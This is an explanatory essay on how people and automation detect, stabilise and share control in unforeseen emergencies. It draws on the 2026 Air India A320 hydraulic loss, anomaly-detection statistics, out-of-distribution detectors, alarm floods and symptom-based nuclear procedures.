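# People and automation in emergencies nobody foresaw: noticing, diagnosing, deciding and sharing control

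## What makes an emergency novel, and who is in charge when it starts

Airliners, power stations, electricity grids, ships and some cars now run under automatic control most of the time, with a person watching. Designers prepare the machine and the person for emergencies using the faults that engineers expect, the procedures for handling them and, for systems that learn from examples, the situations in the training data. A novel emergency is a dangerous situation that none of these covers. The operators have not met it at work or in training, and nobody designed or trained the automation to recognise it.

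A recent aviation case involves most of the difficulties. On 4 August 2026 an Air India Airbus A320 with 145 people on board was cruising at 36,000 feet from Phuket to Delhi when it lost all three of its hydraulic systems. These systems use pressurised fluid to move the steering surfaces on the wings and tail. Fluid cannot pass between the three systems, called green, blue and yellow, so a leak in one should not drain another. The times below come from the *Preliminary Report* (2026) of India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB).

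| Seconds after the first loss | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The flight-control system detects the loss of green |
| 4 | It detects the loss of blue and yellow |
| 5 | The autopilot disengages and a continuous chime sounds |
| 8 | A stall warning (the alarm for a wing about to lose its lift) comes on for two seconds |
| About 9 | Blue returns; yellow and green follow within seconds |

The aircraft rose 372 feet above its assigned altitude and then sank to 292 feet below it. The seat-belt signs were off. Twenty passengers and four cabin crew needed medical help in Delhi, and four of the 24 had serious injuries.

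Airbus's preliminary analysis for the airline explains why the pilots could do so little. When green failed, the aircraft switched automatically to its remaining systems, as designed, according to ABP Live's *Air India Flight Lost Pilot Control For 7 Seconds*. When blue and yellow failed as well, the elevators and ailerons (the surfaces that control pitch and roll) lost power and began to move with the airflow. The ailerons drifted to about 13.5 degrees, which helped to push the nose up. The first officer applied full nose-down input but got "no direct response" from the surfaces, according to the analysis quoted in Reuters' *Air India A320 briefly lost key flight controls during 300 foot drop*. That lasted about four seconds, and then the pressure came back automatically. The published timings differ slightly. The Free Press Journal's *Air India Phuket-Delhi Flight Scare* (2026) cites the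 Airbus analysis as showing that blue and yellow failed one second after green, not four, and that blue returned after seven seconds, not nine.

Nobody has publicly established the cause. The AAIB's preliminary report gives none, and its final report is still to come. Several explanations are under discussion, including the crew's own actions.

One possible explanation is a defect in the power transfer unit, a pump that lets the green or yellow hydraulic system pressurise the other. The unit had been on the aircraft's list of permitted defects since 28 July. The AAIB has not linked this defect to the accident, as The Tribune's *From triple hydraulic loss to PIC drug test* notes, and the unit does not serve the blue system, so it could be at most a partial explanation. Another possibility is faulty instruments. The Free Press Journal reports that Airbus saw signs of a problem with the pressure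 switches, which tell the aircraft's computers whether a system has pressure. The warnings logged in flight do not establish whether any pressure or fluid was lost, according to Business Standard's *Air India Phuket-Delhi flight logged multiple hydraulic failures* (2026).

The unproven allegation about the crew appears in an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times. According to its unnamed sources, the captain accidentally caused the upset while showing the first officer how to handle a hydraulic problem. The supporting arguments are circumstantial. The seat-belt signs were off, but that shows only that the crew did not expect turbulence. The crew flew on to Delhi when they could have landed sooner, which some senior captains take as a sign that they were not alarmed, but a crew that saw every system return to normal might have done the same. The authorities let other A320s keep flying, which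 would make sense if a pilot caused the upset, but also if investigators do not yet know the cause. The captain's confirmatory test for psychoactive substances came back "non-negative", in the AAIB's wording, but Reuters reported in August that no one had established a link between that result and the loss of altitude.

### Three ways to be novel, and novel to whom

It matters which explanation is right, because each would make this a different kind of emergency.

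A new fault is a defect that no one has put on a list. The Air India event was of this kind if a single hidden weakness can take pressure away from three separate systems at once. In a new combination of known faults, each defect has its own entry and procedure, but nobody has worked out what they do together. An example would be an inoperative transfer pump plus a second ordinary defect. In a third kind of emergency, misleading symptoms hide a known fault. If bad pressure switches were behind the Air India event, the crew met a routine defect that looked like a catastrophe, though this explanation would still have to account for the surfaces not responding. If the allegation about a demonstration were true, the event would probably not be fully novel, since somebody on the flight deck would have had a good idea of the cause.

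New combinations of failures are hard to list because there are so many. A system with 100 components, each of which can fail in one way, has 100 possible single failures, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Engineers can write a procedure for each single failure and for the pairs that look dangerous, and they dismiss most of the rest as too improbable to matter.

That dismissal usually depends on an assumption of independence. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each hydraulic system fails once in 10,000 flight hours and that the three failures have nothing to do with one another. The chance of losing all three in the same hour is then

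(1/10,000)³ = 1 in 1,000,000,000,000.

The Hindustan Times puts the number of A320s in operation at over 11,000. If each flew ten hours a day, the fleet would log about 40 million hours a year and would see such a coincidence about once in 25,000 years. So when three systems do disappear within four seconds, a common cause is much more likely than coincidence, such as a shared component, a shared maintenance error, a misleading signal or human action. The multiplication is correct for independent failures, but in most of the dangerous cases the failures are not independent.

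Novelty is also relative, since an event that is new to a particular fault list, training programme or data set may be familiar elsewhere. Unnamed experts told The Free Press Journal that A320 crews have neither a reference procedure nor training for the loss of all three hydraulic systems. NDTV's *Air India Downplayed Phuket Plane Failures With 'Turbulence'?* says of the same warnings that pilots train for exactly these scenarios. Both can be right if the training covers the loss of one system but not of all three. Such a total loss had certainly happened in aviation before. In 1989 a burst engine disabled all three hydraulic systems of a DC-10 over Iowa, and its crew steered with engine thrust.

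The people who build a machine may also know things about it that its operators don't. Boeing's engineers knew that software on the 737 MAX could push the nose down by itself, but the pilots' manual did not describe it, so the crews who encountered it in 2018 faced something new. Training data can leave a similar gap in a system that learns from examples. A driverless car trained on data with no overturned lorries may have no category for one, although any human driver would know what it was.

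This is why the definition of a novel emergency has two halves. If only the automation recognises the situation, it can at least act or alert the person to what is happening. If only the person recognises it, they can take over and follow a drill. The hard case, and the subject here, is when neither recognises it. Anyone dividing work between people and automation therefore has to ask which situations neither would recognise, which is a different question from how many each would recognise.

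### Skill, rule and knowledge

In 1983, Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied how technicians and plant operators find faults, published what became the standard account of why people find unfamiliar events so hard to handle. He distinguished three kinds of behaviour by how much conscious thought they take.

Skill-based behaviour runs without deliberate attention. A cyclist keeps her balance by making small, continuous corrections that she could not easily describe. Rule-based behaviour matches a recognised situation to a stored response. A cook who sees the oil in a pan catch fire puts the lid on, and he need not know why lack of air puts out a flame. People use knowledge-based behaviour when no stored response fits. If the lights go out in half a house and the fuses look sound, the owner has to think about how the wiring probably runs, guess at a cause, and devise a test of the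 guess.

The same instrument can serve all three. An operator may hold a pressure needle on its mark without thinking. She may see the needle enter the red band and close a valve because the procedure calls for it. Or she may notice that the reading is inconsistent with two other gauges and wonder what could make all the readings true at once.

By definition, people in a novel emergency have no practised reflex for the event and no rule linking its symptoms to the right action, so they must reason from what they understand of the system. This is slow because a person can keep only a few possibilities in mind at a time and has to work through them one after another, usually with alarms sounding.

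The Air India crew had no time for any of this. The first hydraulic system returned about four seconds after the autopilot disengaged. The first officer's nose-down input was a fast, practised response to a rising nose, and it would have been sensible on an aircraft that was working normally. A novel event can require slow, careful thinking when there is only time for a quick reaction, which is the main reason to try to gain time before trying to understand the event.

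People also try familiar rules before they accept that none applies, and a rule that nearly fits can delay the harder thinking. A sudden jolt in cruise usually means turbulence, and the first report to the AAIB described the event that way. NDTV reports that the aircraft's maintenance report, printed at 11:14 that morning, listed low pressure in all three hydraulic systems. Two hours later Air India issued a statement about a "turbulence-related event", and that evening it dropped the word "turbulence". Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this was honest misreading and how much was public relations.

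### Knowing that something is wrong, and knowing what

Detection means establishing that something is wrong, and diagnosis means working out which fault or combination of faults explains the symptoms. Diagnosis can lag far behind detection. On flight AI2379, the flight-control system detected a loss at once and everyone on board knew within seconds that something had happened, but two months later the diagnosis is still incomplete.

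Part of the difficulty is that one fault produces many symptoms, some of which cause others. According to The Free Press Journal, the flight's maintenance report listed 13 warnings and three failure messages, including warnings for two emergency exits on the right-hand side. The AAIB found a broken handle on a right-hand exit among the cabin damage, so at least one of those exit warnings may well have been a result of the upset. But someone reading the list in flight would have had no easy way to sort causes from effects, and an open-door warning at 36,000 feet would be alarming if taken as a clue to the cause.

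Detection and diagnosis concern the fault, while situation awareness is the usual term for the state of mind of the person in charge. Most later research uses the definition given by Mica Endsley, an American engineer, which has three levels: perceiving what matters in the surroundings, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. For the first officer, perception would have meant noticing the chime, the disconnected autopilot and the rising nose. Understanding would have meant realising that the controls had no hydraulic power. Projection would have meant judging whether the power would return and, once it had, whether it would stay.

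Each level depends on the one before, and a person can fail at any of them. Someone can read every gauge correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion, or understand the current situation and misjudge what will happen in the next minute. Watching automation for long periods tends to weaken all three. Projection is hardest in a novel emergency, because predicting what a system will do next normally requires some idea of what is wrong with it.

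A safe state partly removes that requirement. It is a condition that the system can be put into and left in while the fault is still unknown. For a train, it is usually a standstill on the track. A nuclear reactor is harder to put into a safe state because its fuel keeps giving off heat after shutdown, and that heat must be removed. An airliner in cruise cannot reach a safe state immediately, because it has to land on a runway first. Until then, the closest it can get is steady level flight, which it can maintain only while it has fuel and working controls.

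### Who is in charge

In most of these systems, a person is in command and automation does the continuous work, such as steering, pumping or balancing. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called this supervisory control. In his account, the supervisor plans what the automation should do, instructs it, monitors it, intervenes when it goes wrong, and learns from what happened.

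"In charge" had at least three meanings on the flight deck of AI2379, an airliner in cruise. The autopilot was moving the controls. The first officer, as "pilot flying", was responsible for the flight path, though with the autopilot engaged the pilot flying mostly manages and checks the automation. The captain was the "pilot monitoring" and had overall command.

This arrangement lets the machine do the tedious work accurately and without fatigue, and leaves the person to handle whatever the designers left out. But the person's hardest work then arrives without preparation, when the automation has reached the limit of its design. The Air India sequence is a severe example. The automation coped with the loss of the green system, which its designers had foreseen. One second after it detected the loss of the other two systems, the autopilot disengaged, and control passed to a first officer whose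 inputs had no effect. The captain then took over, at a time the AAIB does not specify.

### What has to be done, and in what order

An emergency of this kind involves five tasks. People or automation must notice that the system has left its normal condition. They must stabilise it, which means keeping it from getting worse, and bring it to a safe state if there is one. They must then diagnose the fault, at least well enough to act. Somebody must decide what to do. Control must also pass between machine and person, sometimes more than once, without a gap in which neither has it.

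The order is more logical than chronological. Stabilising comes before diagnosis because a system that is getting worse leaves no time to diagnose it first. Deciding should follow diagnosis but often cannot wait for it. Control can transfer at any point, and on AI2379 it did so five seconds after the first loss, before anyone could have formed a theory of the cause.

The crew made their biggest decision after the hydraulic systems were working again and the cabin supervisor had told them about the injuries. They could divert to the nearest airport or continue to Delhi. They continued, and landed almost an hour and a half after the upset. All of the aircraft's hydraulic systems had already failed once, and no one has yet publicly established why.

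## Noticing that something is wrong

A machine can detect a problem without identifying its cause. A hydraulic pressure switch, like those on AI2379, changes state when the pressure drops below a set value, whether from a leak, a failed pump or something nobody has thought of, so it can work in a novel emergency. More elaborate methods also don't depend on identifying the cause. They differ mainly in what they treat as normal and in how many false alarms they raise for a given speed of detection.

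### Limits, residuals and running totals

The oldest method is a fixed limit, but it is hard to decide where to set it. Ordinary noise will trip a limit that is close to the normal reading, while a slow fault can grow for a long time before it reaches one that is far away. A common compromise is to set limits three standard deviations (three sigma) either side of the average. When healthy readings follow the usual bell curve, about one in 370 falls outside those limits by chance.

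A fixed limit also doesn't adjust for what the machine is doing. An engine temperature of 90°C may be normal at full load and alarming at idle. Engineers therefore calculate a residual, the difference between what a sensor reads and what a model of the healthy system predicts. If the model predicts 62°C at idle and the sensor reads 90°C, the residual is 28°C, even though 90°C is well below the engine's upper limit. The model can be a set of physical equations or a forecast from recent readings, and *A Comprehensive Forecasting-Based Framework for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes departures from a forecast as the classical way to find anomalies. However, a forecast that keeps updating on recent data can adjust to a slowly developing fault, so that the residual stays small throughout.

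The cumulative-sum test is designed for small, persistent shifts. It first expresses each reading (or residual) x as a number of standard deviations from its normal average:

y = (x − average) / standard deviation

It then keeps a running total C, which starts at zero:

new C = max(0, old C + y − k)

The test raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k is usually half the shift that the designer wants to detect, so k = ½ for a shift of one sigma. In normal operation, subtracting k keeps pulling the total back to zero. After a shift, small excesses accumulate. If every reading were 1.2 sigma high, each would add 0.7, and the total would pass h = 5 on the eighth reading. A second running total does the same for downward shifts.

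The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares this test, a two-sided cumulative sum with k = ½ and h = 5, with three-sigma limits. Both methods use individual readings whose healthy average and spread are known.

| True shift in the average | Mean samples to alarm, three-sigma limits | Mean samples to alarm, cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370.40 | 465.44 |
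| 0.5 sigma | 155.22 | 38.00 |
| 1 sigma | 43.89 | 10.38 |
| 2 sigma | 6.30 | 4.01 |
| 3 sigma | 2.00 | 2.57 |

The cumulative sum detects a one-sigma shift in about 10 samples, compared with about 44 for the other method, and it raises fewer false alarms. It is slightly slower to detect a sudden large jump, so people often run both methods, according to the chapter. The operator then receives false alarms from both.

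The chapter also gives a variant for use after a repair or adjustment that may not have worked. Starting the total at h/2 instead of zero cuts the average delay in detecting a one-sigma shift from 10.38 samples to 6.35, and makes false alarms only slightly more frequent, at one in 430 samples. This is useful in a novel emergency, where the first remedy is often a guess.

These figures assume that successive readings are independent, and readings from real equipment often aren't. Even when they are, a false alarm every 465 samples means about one per eight-hour shift for each quantity monitored, if the system samples once a minute. A plant with hundreds of sensors needs a much higher threshold, which delays the detection of real problems.

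### Detectors for data unlike the training data

A camera image has no single normal value, so systems that learn from examples can instead use an out-of-distribution detector, which scores how much each input differs from the training data. Some detectors use the system's own uncertainty, treating an image as unfamiliar if no category gets a high probability from the classifier. Others measure how far the input lies from the training examples in the classifier's internal representation.

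Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that both families measure the wrong thing. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns whatever features separate the two, so it may confidently label an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane shares some of those features. They tested 14 image models with detection thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, the uncertainty-based scores also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar images.

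The distance-based detector did no better in their simplest demonstration. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Researchers usually grade detectors by the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing would score 50%. This detector scored 53.7%, because training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs.

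Training a system with an extra category for "anything else" helps it recognise novelties that resemble the examples supplied for that category, and in that sense only extends the fault list. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "anything else". The network then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups.

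Published scores can overstate how well a detector recognises unfamiliar data, because researchers often fit it on half of an unfamiliar data set and test it on the other half. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) instead kept the entire unfamiliar data set out of the fitting. For one flexible detector, the score fell from 98.9% to 91.7% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and from 94.5% to 74.7% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. A simple formula with nothing fitted to unfamiliar data scored 80.8% on CIFAR-100, so the fitting had made the detector worse at recognising anything new. The more flexible fits caused this harm because they had learned to recognise a particular data set. Tuning a single constant on a designated validation set did not cause it.

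No single detector is best in every setting. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the top performer changed from one kind of image to another. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in a simulated lunar lander, and some of the detectors that did well on changed dynamics were slow to respond. On jet-engine data, *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (2026) found no benefit from a large, general pretrained model over models fitted to the engines' own normal running. *AP-OOD* (2026), which proposes a new detector, acknowledges that benchmark results may be weak evidence of general ability, since most plausible new inputs remain untested.

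### What a detector can guarantee

There is one firm guarantee on offer, and it concerns false alarms. The method is conformal anomaly detection, which Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, set out in detail. The designer keeps back some normal data that played no part in training, called the calibration data, and scores each item for strangeness. A new reading then gets the value

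p = (number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score + 1) / (number of calibration scores + 1)

If four of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new score, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. If the system raises an alarm only when p is at or below a chosen level, such as 1%, the probability of a false alarm on a normal reading is at most that level. This limit holds for any scoring method, even a bad one.

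The guarantee requires what statisticians call exchangeability, which roughly means that a new normal reading is as likely to have turned up among the calibration data as after them. This stops being true when a plant ages, the weather changes or the operators switch fuel. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes guarantees of this type as "distribution-free but not distribution-shift-free". Some extensions relax the requirement, including one for sensor signals in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026), but the basic guarantee is weakest in unusual conditions, when people are most likely to want it.

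It also gives no information about missed emergencies. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), for example, calibrates a robot monitor on successful runs, which limits how often the monitor will interrupt another successful run but not how often it will miss a failure.

A monitor can be designed to keep its rate of missed failures below a set limit, but this requires examples of the failure. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) built a monitor to warn test pilots a quarter of a second before sideways acceleration became excessive. They calibrated it on 50 simulated flights in which the acceleration did become excessive, and its miss rate stayed within the limit in further simulations. This method can't be used for emergencies nobody has imagined, because nobody can collect examples of them.

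*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that a detector can't always learn to separate familiar data from new data, even when the two never overlap. It can learn to if they are at least a fixed distance apart. In practice, a detector may therefore miss an emergency that starts out looking almost normal. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists such near cases as an open problem.

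They also warn against assuming that unfamiliar situations are unsafe. A Chinese road sign is unfamiliar to a car developed for Europe, but the car may well be able to drive past it safely. So some alarms will correctly detect something new without helping the operator.

### One real alarm in 500

Novel emergencies are so rare that an alarm with a low false-alarm probability can still be very poor. In a purely illustrative example, a monitor checks a plant once a minute, and each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm. Real novel events happen once in ten years, and the monitor catches 95% of them.

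| Quantity | Per year |
|---|---|
| Checks | 525,600 |
| False alarms | 525,600 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 53 |
| Real alarms | 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.095 ÷ 52.66 ≈ 1 in 554 |

Detecting more events hardly raises the share of alarms that are real. Even if a monitor caught every event, only about 1 in 527 of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false-alarm probability tenfold would raise that to about 1 in 56 if the monitor still caught 95% of events, but a stricter monitor usually catches fewer.

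For false alarms to be about as rare as real ones, the probability of a false alarm at each check would have to be about 1 in 5 million. The conformal formula can't produce a p-value that small without at least 5 million calibration scores, which would take about ten years of normal running to collect at one a minute. Few plants have ten years of records with no changes to the plant in that time.

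Another option is to wait for a second alarm before telling anyone. Two false alarms in a row would be a 1 in 100 million event if false alarms were independent, but a sticking sensor will probably still be sticking a minute later. Assuming independence here is the same mistake as multiplying the failure rates of three hydraulic systems. Confirmation from a different kind of sensor is much stronger evidence.

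An operator in this plant would see about one alarm a week. Someone who dismissed every alarm would be right 99.8% of the time but would miss the only event that mattered. I think it would be unfair to call this operator careless, because the distrust accurately reflects the alarm's record.

False alarms also slow down people who take them seriously. In a laboratory experiment on a maritime control task, 39 maritime students diagnosed disturbances, some of which were false alarms. The false alarms changed how often the students checked each subsystem and made them slower to solve problems. The students also tended to handle disturbances one at a time, which worked poorly when one fault was causing others. The experiment measured speed and checking, so it provides only indirect evidence about trust.

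A second experiment, with 30 students, compared two support tools that gave the same advice. One asked the students to enter the symptoms, and the other only presented the correct action. The students took more incorrect actions with the second tool. This suggests that an alarm should prompt people to look at the evidence as well as tell them what to do.

### When the alarms are true and there are too many

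Every alarm in an alarm flood may be correct, but the alarms arrive faster than anyone can read them. This happens when one fault upsets several parts of a plant, each with its own alarm limits.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, documented a flood of alarms at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, in September 2022. Operators received 3,712 alarms in nearly 12 hours, or about one every 12 seconds, with 281 in the worst ten minutes. People can respond to no more than ten alarms in ten minutes, according to the Board's report as summarised by AIHA (2024), an association of workplace-health specialists.

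Vessels overfilled, and two employees released naphtha, a flammable liquid, onto the ground. The vapour ignited, causing a fatal fire. The Board found that the excess of alarms had contributed to delays and errors in handling the overflow. The plant's instruments had registered the trouble thousands of times, but the operators could not pick out what mattered. Sorting causes from consequences is part of diagnosis, but designers can make it easier by limiting how many alarms one disturbance sets off.

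### How people notice

People can notice things that no sensor was installed to detect. An engineer who has worked beside a pump for years may hear that it sounds wrong, or feel an unfamiliar vibration through the floor. In 1982 the crew of a British Airways Boeing 747 near Java saw a strange glow on the windscreen, and there was a smell of sulphur on board. The weather radar showed nothing unusual because the aircraft was flying through volcanic ash, which is too dry for weather radar to detect. All four engines soon stopped.

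Experienced people compare how things look, sound and smell with what they expect, somewhat as a fault detector computes a residual, the difference between a measured value and the value its model predicts. A mismatch feels wrong before they can explain it. Their expectations can cover a whole pattern, including relations between readings that no designer thought to model. But this kind of noticing depends on being there, and someone who supervises a ship from an office ashore gets only what the sensors transmit.

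We don't know how reliable such hunches are. People retell the stories in which an odd smell turned out to matter, but hardly anyone records the times it came to nothing, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate. Because emergencies are rare, most hunches can be false alarms even when people are good at sensing trouble, and the same is true of alarms from an automated monitor.

People are also poor at watching for long periods. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed roughly 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour, and about a quarter or more in each later half-hour of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It differs from complacency, in which people stop checking automation because it has been reliable.

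Mackworth's volunteers had twelve signals every half-hour and knew what to look for. Someone watching for a novel emergency may wait years for a signal that nobody can describe in advance. A cumulative-sum test, by contrast, applies the same threshold in the eighth hour as in the first. This is a strong reason to have machines watch continuously and have people carry out inspections and follow up whatever seems odd.

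### The first signals of COVID-19

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic allows a rough comparison between people and automated detection. On 27 December 2019, chest scans of a couple at a Wuhan hospital showed hazy patches known as "ground glass". Zhang Jixian, who directed respiratory and critical care medicine there, insisted on scanning their son too, although he had no symptoms of pneumonia. His scan showed the same patches, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A timeline of COVID-19's first weeks in Wuhan* (2021).

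Two sick people in one household could have had an ordinary infection, but the extra scan showed the same unusual lungs in a third person who had no symptoms, which was much harder to explain. Zhang did not know what the disease was, but she had good evidence that something was wrong. Her hospital reported seven cases on 29 December.

Whether clinicians or machines detected the problem first in this episode depends on which clinicians and which machines are compared, although people sometimes cite the episode as a case where clinicians were first.

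The claim is doubtful if it is about Zhang alone. According to a timeline from Oxford University Press (2024), staff at several Wuhan hospitals had reported pneumonia of uncertain cause by 27 December, the day Zhang saw the scans. The same day, a company in Guangzhou identified a new coronavirus, the likely cause, in a sample from a patient at another Wuhan hospital. But somebody must first have thought that patient's illness worth investigating.

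The claim holds up better if it is about clinicians and automated surveillance of public sources. Systems such as HealthMap and BlueDot search news and other online reports for signs of outbreaks, and accounts generally date their first alerts to 30 or 31 December. ProMED, an outbreak-reporting service with human editors, also issued an alert in late December, which brought the virus to the attention of senior World Health Organization officials, according to Greek City Times (2023). The hospital reports came about three days earlier.

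But the systems had very little information to analyze. Kpozehouen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Using Open-Source Intelligence to Detect Early Signals of COVID-19 in China*, searched public sources and found no reports of an outbreak before 31 December, apart from one dated 26 December that its publisher had retracted. They suspect censorship. The clinicians had patients in front of them, so their lead reflects access to information more than a difference in ability between people and machines. A fairer test would have given an automated detector the same scans and admission records, but nobody ran one.

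Clinicians were not especially quick either. The first officially recorded patient fell ill on 8 December, 19 days before Zhang saw the scans, and other patients went to various hospitals in the meantime. A single case of pneumonia in winter is unremarkable, and the pattern appeared only when someone saw several cases together. Kpozehouen and colleagues found a case reported on 22 November that they thought worth investigating, but they knew what they were looking for. A system that raised an alarm over every such report would have had a severe base-rate problem.

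Staff at the hospitals could report "pneumonia of uncertain cause" without first identifying the disease, an advantage that other industries could copy.

### Signs of a poor detection design

Someone judging a detection system can learn a good deal from a few questions about how it runs day to day.

| Warning sign | What to change |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows what share of last year's alarms were real | Record the outcome of every alarm and calculate the share |
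| The supplier quotes one accuracy score | Ask for tests on kinds of novelty kept out of both training and tuning, with the delay before detection |
| Each alarm compares one reading with one fixed limit | Add residuals and cumulative sums, and keep the limits for sudden jumps |
| The calibration data are older than the last major change to the plant | Recalibrate, and don't rely on the promised false-alarm rate until then |
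| One person watches a quiet screen for hours | Let the machine watch, shorten the shifts and schedule physical inspections |
| Staff need a diagnosis before they can report a problem | Accept reports that something looks odd, and let staff order one more test |

Alarm floods need their own measurements because a yearly average hides them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* on the Toledo fire calls for targets for the number of floods and for each flood's duration, alarm count and peak alarm rate. The Board says the refinery's current operator now reviews flood figures daily and monthly and follows up on every console that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

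An alarm may stay silent because the plant is healthy or because the alarm is broken, and the only way to find out is to test it. After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found problems with key alarms and instruments that should have warned operators of danger while a unit was starting up.

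## Keeping the system safe before the fault is known

Once somebody knows that something is wrong, the next job is to stop it getting worse, which often doesn't require knowing the cause. A hospital team treating a collapsed patient checks the airway, then the breathing, then the circulation, and supports whichever is failing. They work out afterwards whether the cause was a heart attack, an overdose or an infection.

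This works because a system usually has far more possible faults than ways of doing serious harm. A nuclear plant has thousands of components that can fail in combination, but the main danger to the public is a release of radioactive material, which has to get past a few barriers first. The list of tasks that protect those barriers is short, whatever has gone wrong.

### From naming the accident to checking the functions

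Until 1979, emergency procedures at nuclear plants were mostly event-based. Operators identified the accident, such as a broken steam pipe, and turned to the procedure for it. The procedures did not cover every accident, and they usually did not cover two at once. A wrong diagnosis led operators to the wrong procedure, as at Three Mile Island in March 1979, where operators misread a leak and cut back the water cooling the core.

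The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then told plant owners to rewrite their procedures so that operators could respond without first identifying the event. The new procedures were symptom-based, meaning that operators check a short list of safety functions and restore any that is failing. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, water under high pressure carries heat from the fuel to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. The procedures for Westinghouse's reactors of this type list six functions in this order.

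| Function | What operators check | How they can restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain reaction stopped | Whether neutron readings are falling | Insert the control rods, inject boron |
| Core cooled | Temperature of the water leaving the core | Inject water, lower the pressure so that more can get in |
| Heat has somewhere to go | Water level and flow in the steam generators | Restore the water supply, or flush water through the core itself |
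| Reactor vessel and pipes intact | Whether they are cooling too fast under pressure | Slow the cooling, reduce the pressure |
| Containment building intact | Pressure and radiation inside it | Close valves, spray water to condense steam |
| Right amount of water in the circuit | Level in the pressuriser, the tank that sets the pressure | Add or drain water |

The chain reaction comes first because a reactor at full power makes about 16 times as much heat as one that has just shut down, far more than the emergency cooling can remove. Core cooling and the route for removing heat come next because they protect the fuel, which holds most of the radioactive material. The vessel and the containment building follow because they are barriers further out. The amount of water comes last because a dangerous shortage would already have shown up as poor core cooling.

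For each function, a short series of yes-or-no questions leads to a colour. Red means operators must drop everything else and restore the function. Orange means they should act promptly once they have checked the whole list, yellow means they can use their judgement, and green means the function is satisfactory. Operators deal with any red function before any orange one, and if two are red, they start with the one higher on the list.

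Crews at Westinghouse plants still try to identify the accident, because a procedure written for a steam-generator leak handles that leak better than a general one. Somebody checks the six functions in parallel, so if the diagnosis is wrong, the colour for one of them should change before the mistake does much damage. France's state-owned utility, EDF, moved further away from diagnosing the accident, with procedures that base actions on the reactor's physical state, which crews reassess repeatedly.

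The approach relies on the instruments, which may be what has failed. Restoring one function can also endanger another. For example, cold water injected to save the core can chill the pressurised steel vessel quickly enough to crack it. The vessel is on the list partly so that operators who are concentrating on the core also check how their remedy affects the vessel.

Pilots learn a much shorter list, usually taught as "aviate, navigate, communicate". They keep the aircraft flying, then work out where it is going, then talk to others. Airbus's drill for unreliable airspeed applies the first item. If the A320's speed readings disagree above 10,000 feet, the pilots set the nose five degrees up with climb thrust, which keeps a healthy aircraft at a reasonable speed whatever the dials show, and then look for the faulty sensor. The first officer's nose-down input on AI2379 followed the same priority.

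### Sparing people the first minutes

People still have to read a symptom-based procedure, and they make many mistakes in the first minutes of an emergency, so nuclear designers try to make sure that nobody has to act at once. Under German rules, automatic systems should control an accident for 30 minutes without human help, and regulators elsewhere have used periods such as 10 or 20 minutes. Operators may act sooner, but designers can't rely on that when they claim a plant is safe. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor extends the period to 72 hours by using gravity and natural circulation to move the cooling water.

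Airline crews have much less time, but Airbus gives them a similar rule. If something fails during take-off, they silence the warning but do nothing else about the failure until the aircraft is on a safe path and at least 400 feet above the runway. A hurried response at 100 feet, such as shutting down the wrong engine, could be worse than the failure.

### Safe states that machines reach on their own

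A reactor trip is the simplest automatic way to keep a system safe before the fault is known. Many plants measure each important quantity with four separate sensors and shut the reactor down when any two show it out of range, so a single broken sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. Electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. A trip cuts the current to the electromagnets, and the rods fall into the core within a few seconds. The rods also fall if the electrical power fails.

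A spacecraft in trouble enters safe mode. It stops its scientific work, turns its solar panels towards the Sun if it has any, points an antenna at the Earth and waits for instructions. NASA's New Horizons probe did this in July 2015, ten days before it passed Pluto, after its main computer tried to compress old data and store new commands at the same time. Although radio signals took about four and a half hours each way, engineers resumed the planned observations within three days, because the probe had kept itself powered and in contact while they investigated.

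NASA changed the rule for the Pluto flyby. If a fault had occurred during those hours, the probe would have restarted and rejoined its timetable, because waiting safely for help would have meant missing Pluto. Whether waiting is acceptable can therefore depend on the stage of a mission as well as on the machine.

A driverless car has a minimal-risk condition, normally a standstill somewhere that makes a crash less likely. The car slows, chooses between stopping in its lane and pulling over, switches on its hazard lights and contacts a remote assistant. That choice depends on some diagnosis of what has happened. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, and staying still would have been safer, but its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled towards the kerb and dragged her about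 20 feet.

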